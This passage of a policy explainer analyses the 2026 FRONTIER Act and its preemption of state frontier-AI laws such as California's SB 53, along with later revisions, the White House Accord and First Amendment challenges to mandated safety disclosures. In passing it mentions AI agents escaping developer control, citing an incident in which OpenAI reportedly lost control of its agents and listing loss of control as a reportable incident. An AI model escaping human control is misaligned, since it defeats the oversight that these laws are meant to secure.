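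The sponsors moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced a revised version of the draft's rules on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. General laws would still apply, including the ones Bonta used to sue OpenAI.

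According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI also praised the narrower preemption and the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though AVERI has an obvious interest in a law that requires audits.

### What the July bill would add and take away

If Congress had simply copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, it would have enacted something like the Copy and Cap Act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is harder to judge, because it would require more than any state does now. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), differs from SB 53 in several important ways:

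| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Content of the framework | Ten topics, with no minimum standard | Federal minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | Optional | Annual audit, plus an assessment of adequacy for very large developers |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable without any injury |
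| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

Under the bill, Birch could no longer rely on a framework whose commitments are hedged with "may." The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and if Birch were a very large developer, a licensed verification organization would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. If Birch broke a rule for 30 days, it could owe $30 million. The Hugging Face hack would also be much easier to classify, since OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. Someone would still have to establish that the main research model was a frontier model.

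The test of adequacy is loose because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so expected benefits of $5 billion would be enough to pass. The company would collect much of the benefit, even though people unconnected to it might bear most of the loss.

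The bill's emergency power is also narrow. The Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and a provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Still, no state official has even this power under current law. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

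For companies already covered by SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would therefore strengthen the rules as soon as it took effect. But it would limit what states could add later. Much of AB 1 would fall within the three areas closed to states, including its resident evaluators and its 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York's new office could no longer write stricter reporting rules either.

Drift would make this worse because the bill lets federal officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient training made smaller models just as dangerous, officials could not extend the law to cover them. A state that tried to cover them would first have to persuade a court that the ban on state rules did not apply.

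The word "new" in the preemption clause could also be read in two ways. If it refers to duties that states create after the federal act passes, the act would preempt AB 1 but not SB 53. If it refers to any duty beyond the federal ones, the act could also preempt parts of SB 53. Trahan's summary supports the second reading because it describes the clause as targeting laws that states have already passed, but a judge would start with the text.

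The preemption clause might not cover two provisions that SB 53 left out, a ban on releasing dangerous models and liability for harm, because neither is a transparency, auditing or incident reporting requirement. On this wording, Congress would stop states from improving the kind of law they have been passing but leave some room for the kind that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Companies would argue that federal law preempts a state release ban anyway, because the ban obstructs the federal system of emergency orders.

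The bill would reduce liability in one respect, by making licensed verification organizations immune from suits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A victim's family could still sue the developer, but not an evaluator who had merely been careless. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would also remove one reason to do the work well.

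States would keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could request companies' reports and sue for penalties. However, under the bill's rules on verification, a state could not sue a company while the US attorney general was suing it over the same violation, and a later federal suit would pause a state suit already under way. If the federal government then settled the claims leniently, California might have nothing left to pursue.

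### "Floor preemption" and the next Congress

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace this clause with what she calls "floor preemption." The revised act would preserve state laws that protect people more than it does and preempt weaker ones. Illinois could keep an audit stricter than the federal one, and California could still pass AB 1.

A floor is easy to apply to the minimum wage because courts only have to compare two numbers, but AI laws are harder to rank. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, while federal law allows a week but also covers near misses. The state law is stricter on timing but narrower in scope. If courts compare the laws clause by clause, a company might have to follow the stricter parts of each. If courts compare them as a whole, one judge might uphold a state law that another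 would strike down. The full text of the revised bill was not yet public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A floor also gives companies less of what they want from a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and is a poor guide to the frontier laws. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on all kinds of subjects, while the laws on catastrophic risk affect only a handful of companies and use nearly the same definitions. The total therefore overstates the patchwork those companies face, though AB 1 would widen the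 differences.

None of the federal proposals had displaced any state law by early December 2026:

| Federal measure | Effect on state frontier laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Directs lawsuits, funding conditions and agency proceedings | Signed, with no apparent suit against the three frontier laws |
| March 2026 recommendations | Ask Congress to preempt state AI laws | Not enacted |
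| Great American AI Act | Would bar laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft from June, with its frontier rules revised as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Would bar new state duties in three areas | Introduced and sent to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Would let more protective state laws stand | Summary published, full text still to come |

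LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the July bill after its referral to committees. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the midterm elections. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad ban on state laws much less likely. Floor preemption still wouldn't be easy to enact, because Trump would have to sign the bill or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If the House rejected a ceiling and Trump vetoed a floor, the states could keep regulating.

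Pressure from AI companies could get a federal law through Congress. OpenAI already wants mandatory federal rules, and AB 1 would give every large developer a stronger reason to seek a compromise in Washington. Stricter state laws may therefore make a federal law more likely, including one that limits further state legislation.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments directly from the companies. It announced them on September 29, 2026, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

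The accord can't preempt state laws because a voluntary agreement isn't federal law, but it may still affect the states. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires an audit, and industry groups will find it harder to argue that nobody can do the audits. Those groups could also argue that the accord makes state audit laws unnecessary. However, a company that leaves the accord only breaks a promise, while Illinois could fine it for going without an audit.

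SB 53 gives one part of the accord some legal force. California could seek a fine if a large developer falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards against catastrophic risk, but it could not use SB 53 against a developer that openly admitted it had not hired an auditor.

### Whether a state can make companies publish

A court could also strike down SB 53 without any action by Congress. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. In his order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information.

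Governments often require companies to disclose information, such as the calories in a sandwich or the side effects of a drug. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed such rules for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services, if the rules are reasonable and not too burdensome. When a law makes a company express an opinion, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

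The leading case against California is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in September 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A 2022 state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It did not treat the reports as commercial speech, because they did not advertise anything, and it found that they made each company take a position on politically contested questions. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the reporting requirements at issue.

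SB 53 differs because the safety frameworks it requires cover a company's own product and practices, such as how it tests a model or protects the weights, rather than what political speech it tolerates. The company also chooses its own thresholds and wording. This vagueness weakens SB 53 as regulation but helps it here, because a law that dictated what companies must say about the risks would look more like compelled opinion.

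The comparison is less favorable to SB 53 in other respects. A safety framework isn't an advertisement either, so a court might again decline to treat it as commercial speech. Experts also disagree about whether AI could escape human control. A developer that considers the idea fanciful could object that SB 53 makes it write about the risk as though it were real. California could reply that the developer can call the risk negligible in its framework, as long as it explains how it reached that assessment.

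Another Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024), may be a closer precedent. The court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report whether their services could expose children to harmful material. SB 53 also makes companies assess risks and describe how they reduce them. But the children's law in effect asked companies to judge speech that children might see, while SB 53 covers risks from weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

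Later rulings on AI laws are mixed. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal district judge struck down a California law on deceptive election content that also required labels on AI-made parody. That case involved political satire, which the First Amendment protects especially strongly. A challenge to SB 53 would be more like xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 another district judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. Neither decision binds a court hearing a challenge to SB 53.

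SB 53's confidential duties would probably survive a court challenge more easily than its public ones. Companies routinely send regulators facts about accidents, and an incident report doesn't force a developer to tell the public anything. The duty to follow a framework regulates conduct, but it would have little effect if a court struck down the duty to write one.

A federal law would face the same problem, since the First Amendment also binds Congress. If a court rejected SB 53's frameworks as compelled speech, companies could use the same argument against those in the FRONTIER Act. A duty to test a model, or to hold back a dangerous one, would be less vulnerable to that argument, though a ban on publishing model weights might raise its own speech claim. California chose disclosure as the more modest form of regulation, but disclosure is easier to challenge under the First Amendment than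 a safety duty would be.
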